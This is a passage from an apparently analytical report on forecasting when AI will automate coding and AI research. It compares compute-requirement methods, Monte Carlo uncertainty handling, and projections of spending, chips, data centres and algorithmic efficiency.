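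The target of 32 is the full AI Futures Model's median. Kokotajlo uses a lower figure because the full model leaves out the fact that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks. The difference moves the date by less than four months, whereas the choice of time-horizon target could move it by years. The method's main advantage is therefore that it moves the uncertainty to the present, where a company could reduce it by running better studies of its own engineers.

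The full model uses today's uplift and its doubling time to infer the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the model, the automated share of coding follows an S-shaped curve that heads towards 105%, so the share reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. A curve that levelled off at 100% would always leave some coding for people to do, which the authors consider unrealistic. With the 105% curve, uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially at first and faster near the end.

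The August version also corrected a double count. Earlier versions treated the current rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI, although AI was already contributing. They then added AI's help again, which made their forecasts for the Automated Coder too early.

### Revenue

The third way to set the requirement uses the leading AI developer's annual revenue. In December, the AI Futures Project tried the crudest version, which assumed that revenue of about $20 billion would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would equal world output around the end of 2031.

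In August the group replaced time on the horizontal axis with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. In the model, ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and better software adds a steady number each year at the current pace of research. The best AI model at the time scored 161, and the index was rising by 15 points a year.

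So far the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. If a forecaster expects the company that builds an Automated Coder to earn 30 times what the leader earns now, the index has to rise another 22 points, which takes about a year and a half at the current rate. Tying revenue to ability lets the forecast account for slower data centre construction or faster research, which extrapolating revenue over time cannot do.

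The fit leaves out other factors that raise revenue, such as higher profit margins and using a larger share of compute to serve customers. To allow for them, the estimate assumes that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years. At sixfold growth, the same 30-fold increase takes 1.9 years. Davidson's objection that revenue lags behind ability applies here too, and a company might use an Automated Coder for its own research before selling it.

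The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for an Automated Coder, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs to all three and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output first, and they accept that they may have been biased without noticing. Each author then weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and adjusted the result by judgement.

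| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that developers go as fast as technology allows. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date from his simple calculation because AI speeds up its own development in the full model.

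### Kwa's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa built a version with eight, to see whether the conclusions survive and to avoid time horizons altogether. His milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Two equations make up the model:

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f(t) = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E_{hac})\big)$$

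The first describes the efficiency of AI software, S, which improves with human labour L and compute C. As in Davidson's model, people work only on the share of tasks that AI cannot do, 1 − f, so L/(1 − f) is the labour on each of those tasks. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β again describes how much harder ideas become to find.

In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The automated share f reaches one half when effective compute CS equals E_hac. The automation velocity v sets how fast f rises after that. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

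Kwa assumes that the automated tasks are never the bottleneck, so the uplift is 1/(1 − f), the lowest gain that Davidson's formula allows. This connects Kwa's model with Kokotajlo's simple calculation, because uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), the odds that AI can do a given task. For a logistic curve these odds are a power of effective compute:

$$\text{uplift} - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E_{hac}}\right)^{v}$$

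If effective compute grows exponentially, uplift minus 1 does too, as Kokotajlo assumed.

Kwa thinks AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. The middle values are 37.5% and about 2.8. He assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The odds, meaning the share of the work AI can do divided by the share it can't, are 0.6 at 37.5% and 99 at 99%, a 165-fold increase. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 165 (5.1) by 2.8 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 13 (2.56) gives about 5.6 years, so AI would reach 99% around the summer of 2031.

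Kwa's full simulation gives a somewhat later date, with a median of late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 in his conclusions. He advises against putting much weight on the exact date. The simulation comes out later because growth does not stay at 13-fold. With mid-range inputs and no further automation, software progress would slow from fivefold towards 3.5-fold a year as ideas got harder to find. Kwa also assumes that after 2029 compute grows more slowly and the research workforce grows by 10% a year instead of doubling.

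Automation only weakly offsets this. Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 99% gives each remaining human task 62 times as much labour, but with the mid-range α of about 0.21, that increases the rate of research only about 2.4-fold.

The automation velocity matters more than the starting point. In the simple calculation, the answer falls from 6.2 years to 5.0 if today's automated share is changed from 25% to 50%, but rises from 3.0 years to 8.4 if 1/v is changed from 1.5 to 4.2. In Kwa's sensitivity test, v and β also have the largest effects. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, which corresponds to a 1/v of 1.5 if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. This is the bottom of Kwa's range, and the middle implies a doubling time of nine months. Their milestones also differ, since 99% automation is an uplift of 100 for all research and Kokotajlo's target is an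 uplift of 20 for coding. But even with a target of 20, Kwa's middle values give late 2029, a year and a half after Kokotajlo's date.

Kwa calls three of his assumptions deliberately conservative: that AI never automates everything, that automated tasks cannot substitute for the rest, and that the horizon does not grow superexponentially. His choice to multiply labour and compute together (a Cobb-Douglas function) instead favours faster progress, because it implies that unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either one limits the benefit of the other. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little for the choice of function to matter much.

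He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. His sensitivity test supports this within the model, where the date moves past 2036 only if velocity is low and returns also diminish steeply, but it does not test the model itself. He doubts that anyone could check the model against data from before 2026, because AI did so little research before 2025 that automation, the model's main effect, would hardly show up.

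### The November 2026 revision

METR published evidence on that effect in November 2026, in an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

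Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold takes far more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. At the middle value of α in Kwa's model, research runs 1.7 times as fast only if researchers can put about 12 times as much labour into each remaining task, which requires AI to have automated over 90% of the work. Possible explanations are that AI has automated that much of the work at Anthropic, that labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or that METR's estimate is too high. The AI Futures Model offers another, that AI is already improving the choice of experiments as well as their execution.

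The group responded partly by keeping only those simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Other methods put it later:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
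| Extension of the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially.

Filtering the simulations is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were off. But very few of Kokotajlo's original simulations matched, so the filtered date depends on combinations of inputs that he had thought unlikely. An attempt to find out why the model had been wrong reached no firm conclusion, and if its structure is at fault, the February date means little.

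Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that forecast dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

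Internal figures from another company suggest lower ability, though not obviously slower growth. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A line through the two groups puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research work at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is close to the rate the forecasters assume, but both horizons are much shorter than the roughly 12 hours Opus 4.6 had already reached on METR's tasks in early 2026.

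In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. A forecaster who says an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year therefore has to specify whether that means benchmark tasks or the company's own work. On these figures, a year of the company's own work would take several more doublings.

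## Stating the uncertainty over the requirement

Every way of estimating the compute requirement relies on at least one number that nobody has measured. Forecasters therefore give each uncertain input a range, pick thousands of random combinations of values and calculate the requirement for each, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. If 40% of the combinations give a requirement below 10³⁰ FLOP, the forecast is a 40% chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough. The result depends on where the ranges came from, how the forecaster combined them and any later adjustments. The Direct Approach is a good example to examine because Epoch AI published its settings.

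### From two polled ranges to 18 orders of magnitude

Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that a transformative model's text would have to pass as human for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, or about a third of a scientific manuscript to 40 manuscripts. This range spans a little over 2 orders of magnitude. Required compute rises as the 6.5th power of the length, so the compute range spans about 13 orders of magnitude.

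The range for the slowdown factor, 9.8 to 290, spans 1.5 OOM, which corresponds to about 9.5 OOM of compute. But it runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile, whereas the token range runs from the 10th to the 90th. Epoch AI used a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) for both, so the slowdown range can be converted to match. Its 10th and 90th percentiles are 6.6 and 433, which correspond to a range of almost 12 OOM of compute.

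Adding the two widths would overstate the total, because a single draw seldom has both inputs at their extremes. For independent inputs, the squares of the widths add instead:

$$\sqrt{13.3^2 + 11.8^2} \approx 17.8 \text{ OOM}$$

With DeepMind's published scaling law, the median requirement is about 10³⁴ FLOP, and the 80% interval runs from roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 to about 10⁴³ FLOP.

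The two inputs are probably not independent, though. A judge with better tools has a lower slowdown, and fooling that judge for ten pages takes more ability than fooling a casual reader for ten pages. A lower slowdown should therefore go with a shorter token target. Because the requirement depends on the target divided by the slowdown, the two errors partly cancel, and sampling the two inputs independently makes the interval too wide.

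Both ranges came from a poll of Epoch's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the answers using an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever they thought suited the input better. If two colleagues guess slowdowns of 10 and 290, for example, the arithmetic mean is 150 and the geometric mean is 54, and the implied requirements differ almost 800-fold. The median token target, about 21,000, is also odd because Epoch AI anchored the target to a typical manuscript of 5,600 tokens. The difference multiplies the requirement by more than 5,000.

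The scaling law adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI also drew its constants from bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the exponent β. Moving β one standard deviation in either direction gives a median requirement of about 10³² or about 10³⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI centered the constant B on 411, with a standard deviation of only 25. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law a year later and got 2,085, which is 67 standard deviations from 411.

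Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in May 2024, used the refitted constants in an Epoch AI notebook that implements a version of the model. This lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

### Learning from AI that already exists

About 9% of the draws from the two polled inputs give a requirement below 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run when Epoch AI built the model. Those draws imply that transformative AI should already exist. Barnett and Besiroglu decided against deleting them and scaling up the rest, because a requirement just under 10²⁵ would become impossible while one just over it became slightly more likely than before. But if a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produced nothing close to transformative AI, a run twice as large probably wouldn't either.

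They admitted that they had no principled way to do better, and used a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at some average rate. Epoch AI's version sets the rate so that, if developers train at the requirement R, transformative AI arrives on average once a year. At any other amount of training compute C, the yearly rate is

$$\lambda(C) = \left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{0.3}$$

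and the chance that nothing arrives in t years is e^(−λt). Epoch AI then entered a simplified history with no transformative AI in it: eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵. Each possible requirement keeps a share of its original probability equal to the chance of that history.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Share kept with a cut-off at 10²⁵ | Share kept with the Poisson update |
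|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁴ | 0% | 5% |
| 10²⁶ | 100% | 46% |
| 10²⁸ | 100% | 82% |
| 10³⁰ | 100% | 95% |
| 10³⁵ | 100% | 99.8% |

By a rough calculation with the two polled inputs, this removes about a seventh of the total probability. After rescaling, the 10th percentile of the requirement rises by more than three orders of magnitude, the median by about one, and the 90th percentile by half an order of magnitude.

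The exponent of 0.3 considerably affects the low end of the distribution, although Epoch AI says it only determines how smooth the update is. With an exponent of 1, a requirement of 10²⁶ would keep 90% of its probability instead of 46%, and the curve would be close to the cliff again. The formula also means that the requirement R is no longer a threshold, because a developer who kept training at a thousandth of R would have a 12% chance of success every year and would eventually succeed. One can reasonably read this as time spent finding the right way to use the compute, but that reading doesn't match the rest of the model.

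The update also goes out of date, so anyone who reuses the published distribution has to update it for the years since 2023. After two more years of runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP would keep 30% of its probability instead of 82%.

A forecast can also count the same evidence twice. Cotra had already removed low requirements from her distribution, so when Davidson borrowed it, he left the requirement alone and redrew only his other inputs if a combination implied too much automation today. His test is also a cut-off. A combination that implies AI could already automate 0.9% of the economy keeps its full weight, and he rejects one that implies 1.1%. Because the test depends on several inputs at once, the distribution over requirements doesn't drop sharply at any particular value.

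### The five-sevenths adjustment

To turn its upper bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI shrank each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP:

$$\log_{10} R_{\text{new}} = 25 + \tfrac{5}{7}\,(\log_{10} R - 25)$$

No evidence supports the fraction. It lowers the median by about three orders of magnitude, which fits Epoch AI's belief about how loose the bound was, but it lowers the 90th percentile by more than five.

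The form of the adjustment is a bigger problem than its size. Multiplying every distance by 5/7 also makes the interval two sevenths narrower, but it should become slightly wider, because nobody knows how loose the bound is. A forecaster could instead subtract a random amount, say between zero and six OOM. The median would still fall by about three OOM, but the 90th percentile would be near 10⁴¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁸. The formula also raises any requirement below 10²⁵, for example from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, although an upper bound can only be too high. This does little harm, because the Poisson update removes most such values.

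The pivot was the largest training run of 2023, which is unrelated to how much easier it is to match experts than to imitate them. The comparison with chess and Go that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed would at least measure that difference in those games.

### Sampling, mixing and adjusting by hand

Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value for each of his inputs. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Each half is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw falls outside the range from the conservative value to the aggressive one.

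Davidson also correlated the inputs. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chips probably does too. A high requirement for full automation goes with a wide gap between partial and full automation, because the last tasks may need a kind of training that uses much more compute. A low requirement goes with fast growth in spending, because spending would start from a lower base. So a draw with a low requirement also tends to have a small gap and rapid investment, which makes very short takeoffs more common than they would be with independent draws. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. His hard limits on each input understate them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

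METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) draws its parameters independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line to zero. The model gives a date after 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6 and β is above about 0.9. If the triangles peak in the middle of their ranges, about 10% of draws have a 1/v that high and 4% have a β that high. Only about one draw in 250 has both, so nearly all draws give a date of 2036 or earlier.

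If the two parameters rose and fell together, it would be one draw in 25. Such a correlation seems plausible, since a field running out of good ideas might also find the remaining tasks harder to automate. The result also depends on the ends of the ranges. Kwa notes that David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2 instead of 1.5 and 4.2, which raises the chance of a value above 3.6 from 10% to 16%.

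The AI Futures Project has three methods of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder. Each simulation uses one method, and weights determine how often each is used, so the output is a mixture of the three methods' results rather than their average. If one method gives 2028 and another 2034, each give or take a year, their average is 2031, which is unlikely under both methods. An even mixture keeps both peaks and spreads from 2027 to 2035. Cotra's combination of six anchors is also a mixture, which is why it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

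The group's forecasters then adjusted the output by hand. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried about unknown problems, and that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might hold AI back more than a lack of technical skill. His cuts have almost the same effect as assigning a one-in-eight chance that the model is wrong and no Automated Coder arrives before 2035. Stating that chance directly would be clearer, because readers could then argue about it.

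### What sampling leaves out

Sampling covers uncertainty about a model's parameters but assumes that its equations are right, so it cannot show how likely they are to be wrong. Barnett and Besiroglu recognised this about their own estimate, which assumed the form of the Hoffmann scaling law. Drawing a thousand values of β shows how the estimate changes if loss follows a steeper or shallower power law, but it gives no probability to loss following some other curve beyond the tested range.

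The sampling also doesn't capture the effect of small decisions about how to build the model. Convergence Analysis got a median of 2054 from Epoch AI's notebook and 2033 from its interactive website, though both used the same scaling law. It suspected that the two used different polled ranges and generated the requirements differently. The 21-year gap is larger than the change from refitting the scaling law.

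Lifland made a similar complaint about Kwa's model, which he thought gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than his model implied. But he argued against widening the parameter ranges to match, because the difference comes from something the model omits. Widening a range is a poor substitute for modelling a missing mechanism, but readers still need to know how much probability he would put on the omission. His published median and ranges do not include it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found a similar omission in its own model. Earlier versions had ignored the time needed to retrain AI with better software, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

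### Why late dates remain possible

A symmetrical distribution over the requirement, measured in OOM, usually gives a lopsided distribution over dates. Suppose the supply of effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP today and grows by 1 OOM a year for six years, then by only 0.1 OOM a year as spending and algorithms approach their limits. If the requirement's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 10²⁸, 10³² and 10³⁶ FLOP, the waits are 1, 5 and 36 years. The percentiles are four OOM apart, but supply takes 4 years to get from the first to the second and 31 years to get from the second to the third.

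Epoch AI's results have this shape, with a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Convergence Analysis changed one input at a time in the interactive model and found that each further OOM added more time than the last. The table's second column is calculated from the 6.5th power and leaves out the later adjustments.

| Change to the inputs | Rise in the median requirement (OOM) | Median date |
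|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100 | 2.5 | 2039 |
| Token target ten times as long | 6.5 | 2057 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 8 | 2076 |

The first 2.5 orders of magnitude in the table add six years, and the last 1.5 add 19. Changes in the other direction moved the median by only a few years because the Poisson update had already ruled out most low requirements.

Davidson's simulations also have a long tail, even though AI speeds up its own development in them. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of his model's results, puts the 80th percentile for full automation at 2070, 27 years after the median, and 11% of the simulations do not reach full automation by 2100. Feedback from AI speeds up development only once AI is able to help, and if the requirements are high enough, growth in supply slows before then. Epoch AI's model has no such feedback, and Epoch AI warns that models like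 it can overstate the chance of very late dates.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that Cotra's distribution leaves room for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Faster growth in compute cannot shorten the part of the tail that comes from this possibility.

### Judging a stated interval

A reader can test a published interval with a few checks:

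- Compare like with like. For a lognormal input, an 80% interval is about 1.24 times as wide in OOM as a 70% interval.
- Find the base year of the algorithms. Davidson's report gives his requirement in 2020 algorithms and the results page for his model gives it in 2022 algorithms. At his rate of software progress, the difference is less than a factor of two, but at threefold a year it would be a factor of nine.
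- Look for conditions. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's chart showed dates on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down.
- Ask who chose the ranges, and whether any experiment could have produced a different answer.
- Work out which input supplies most of the width, and whether the forecaster drew it independently of the others.
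- Check that evidence from existing AI enters exactly once, and up to what date.
- See whether the range ends at a hard limit. In Kwa's model, no draw has a 1/v above 4.2, so the output says nothing about a world where it is 5.
- Look for an explicit probability that the model itself is wrong, and for whether the forecaster chose it before seeing the result.

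## Projecting how much compute training runs will have

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster must project how fast effective compute will grow. Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and the gain from better algorithms. Outsiders can now track whole companies' spending and hardware fairly well, but they know much less about how much compute goes into a single training run. Estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms differ by more than a factor of ten.

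### Spending

To project the compute available for training, Epoch AI's 2023 model starts with a largest run costing $61 million, based on a tentative guess at GPT-4's cost. Spending on the largest run then multiplies by 2.46 to 3.46 each year (an 80% interval). At that pace a single run would eventually cost more than the world produces, so the model caps spending at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. The median cap is about 0.14%, or $165 billion at the model's figure of $117 trillion for world output in 2023.

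Spending slows as it nears the cap. If v is the spending that the trend would give and l is the cap, the model uses

$$\kappa(v,l) = l\left(1 - e^{-v/l}\right)$$

Far below the cap, spending is almost exactly v. It is 63% of the cap when the trend reaches the cap, and 95% when the trend reaches three times the cap.

Epoch AI settled on these growth rates only in October 2023. Its earlier range of 34% to 91% a year came from the very largest runs, while the new one comes from all significant runs. Spending would take 16 years to grow from $61 million to $165 billion at the middle of the old range, and a little over seven at the middle of the new one. The model's published equations still contain the old rate. They also multiply chip performance by at least 250 for specialised designs from the first year, although the text describes 250 as the most that such designs could add.

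The new range has been more accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost around $500 million. That is 2.9-fold growth a year from $61 million in 2023. Growth at the top of the old range would have led to a cost of about $220 million.

The cap is looser than it looks because the model spreads a chip's cost over its working life, which is about three years when hardware is improving by 30% a year. A 100-day run uses only an eleventh of that life. To carry out a $165 billion run, a company would therefore need about $1.8 trillion worth of chips, or 1.5% of world output in 2023, and investors would have to fund the full amount.

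Companies' total compute spending has grown at least as fast as the model's training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025.

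Most of this money first passes through the large cloud companies that build the data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that their capital spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five of them were on course to spend more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on reserves. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors can point to sales, since the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026).

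### Chips, sites and power

Compute has become cheaper more slowly than spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023 would grow to about 9 × 10¹⁷ at the end of 2026.

Developers who rent their chips may not have seen that gain in FLOP per dollar recently. The hourly rental price of a graphics chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for a tight supply, so each dollar bought about 23% fewer FLOP. The supply formula assumes that spending does not affect the price of compute. But when developers want more chips than the factories can deliver, part of any extra spending raises the price.

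A forecaster therefore also needs to know how many chips the industry can make. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions to that capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown that are not statistically significant. The total has grown faster than additions because it was still catching up with the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually fall to the same rate. Spending trends suggest a similar rate, because capital spending that grows 70% a year on chips that improve 30% a year buys 2.2 times as much compute each year.

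The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI disclosed data centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or fourfold growth a year. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if the company takes a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need the entire world total in under three and a half years.

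After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion, and judged this feasible only if AI was already speeding up economic growth dramatically. If spending stopped growing, the stock of chips would still increase for years because new chips would arrive faster than old ones wore out.

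The size of a single site matters for training because a large run needs its chips to exchange results constantly. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the sites that had held the record for computing capacity, and those that companies planned to open next:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
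| March 2026 | New Carlisle, expanded | 690,000 |
| July 2026, planned | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (for Google DeepMind) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The record had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had found a slower doubling time of nine months for the leading machines. Power at the largest site has doubled only every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, and the record has grown faster than power mostly because chips do more with each watt. The plans imply a slowdown, with the record doubling about every ten months from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. The seven-month trend would have put it at 6.5 million by January 2028. A larger site could still appear, because builders can take a site from empty land to operation in under two years and Epoch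 AI's data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

If chips run at a third of their peak speed and a training run lasts 100 days, each H100-equivalent contributes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Colossus 2 could then carry out a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Hyperion one of about 10²⁸, if the whole site were devoted to the run.

### The share that goes to one run

Developers use compute for many things besides final training runs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Based on media reports, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or customers. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably cost between $200 million and $500 million to train. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so its biggest run took roughly 4% to 10% of that.

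That share can fall even while the total rises. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5's pretraining would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if that pattern had continued.

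The reason is a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then, with reinforcement learning for reasoning, tripling the small post-training budget could improve a model at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time than it could spare while rivals were ahead on coding.

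Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. One estimate was that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute would at least double the compute of the whole run.

Forecasters who project "the largest run" have to decide whether they mean the run that used the most compute or the run behind the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute of the biggest runs grew about fivefold a year, a total of 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). But most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, an increase of under half an OOM.

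Nobody outside the companies can say whether the two have converged again. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, and most of the leading models of 2026 have no public estimate. The first model it estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates to about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, but it can count only models whose developers disclose enough for an estimate.

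### How much better algorithms are worth

The gain from better algorithms is the factor by which they cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates differ mainly because researchers choose different performance levels and starting points.

| Estimate | Performance that has to match | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 (2012 to 2023) | Prediction error on text | 2.5-fold on average |
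| Epoch AI, 2023 | Accuracy at recognising images | 2.5-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR's time horizon | 3.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and others, 2025 | A scale that combines benchmarks | 4- to 8-fold |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | An ability that a frontier model already has | about 60-fold |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI worked on two of these estimates. The 2024 one used several hundred language models and found a total gain of 22,000-fold over 11 years. Larger models also tended to be newer, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and date. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of 10, which would leave a gain of roughly twofold a year.

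For the later estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a single scale of ability. Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so few models separated by several years have taken the same tests. The researchers gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and fitted

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

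where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, a model from 2023 and one from 2025 get comparable numbers even if they share no test. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

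They used this scale to find later models that matched a given older one with less compute, and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of about four to eight a year, depending on the older model. They describe this rate as higher than earlier work found but broadly consistent with it. One would expect a higher figure, because a scale built from benchmarks reflects post-training improvements that barely change the prediction error.

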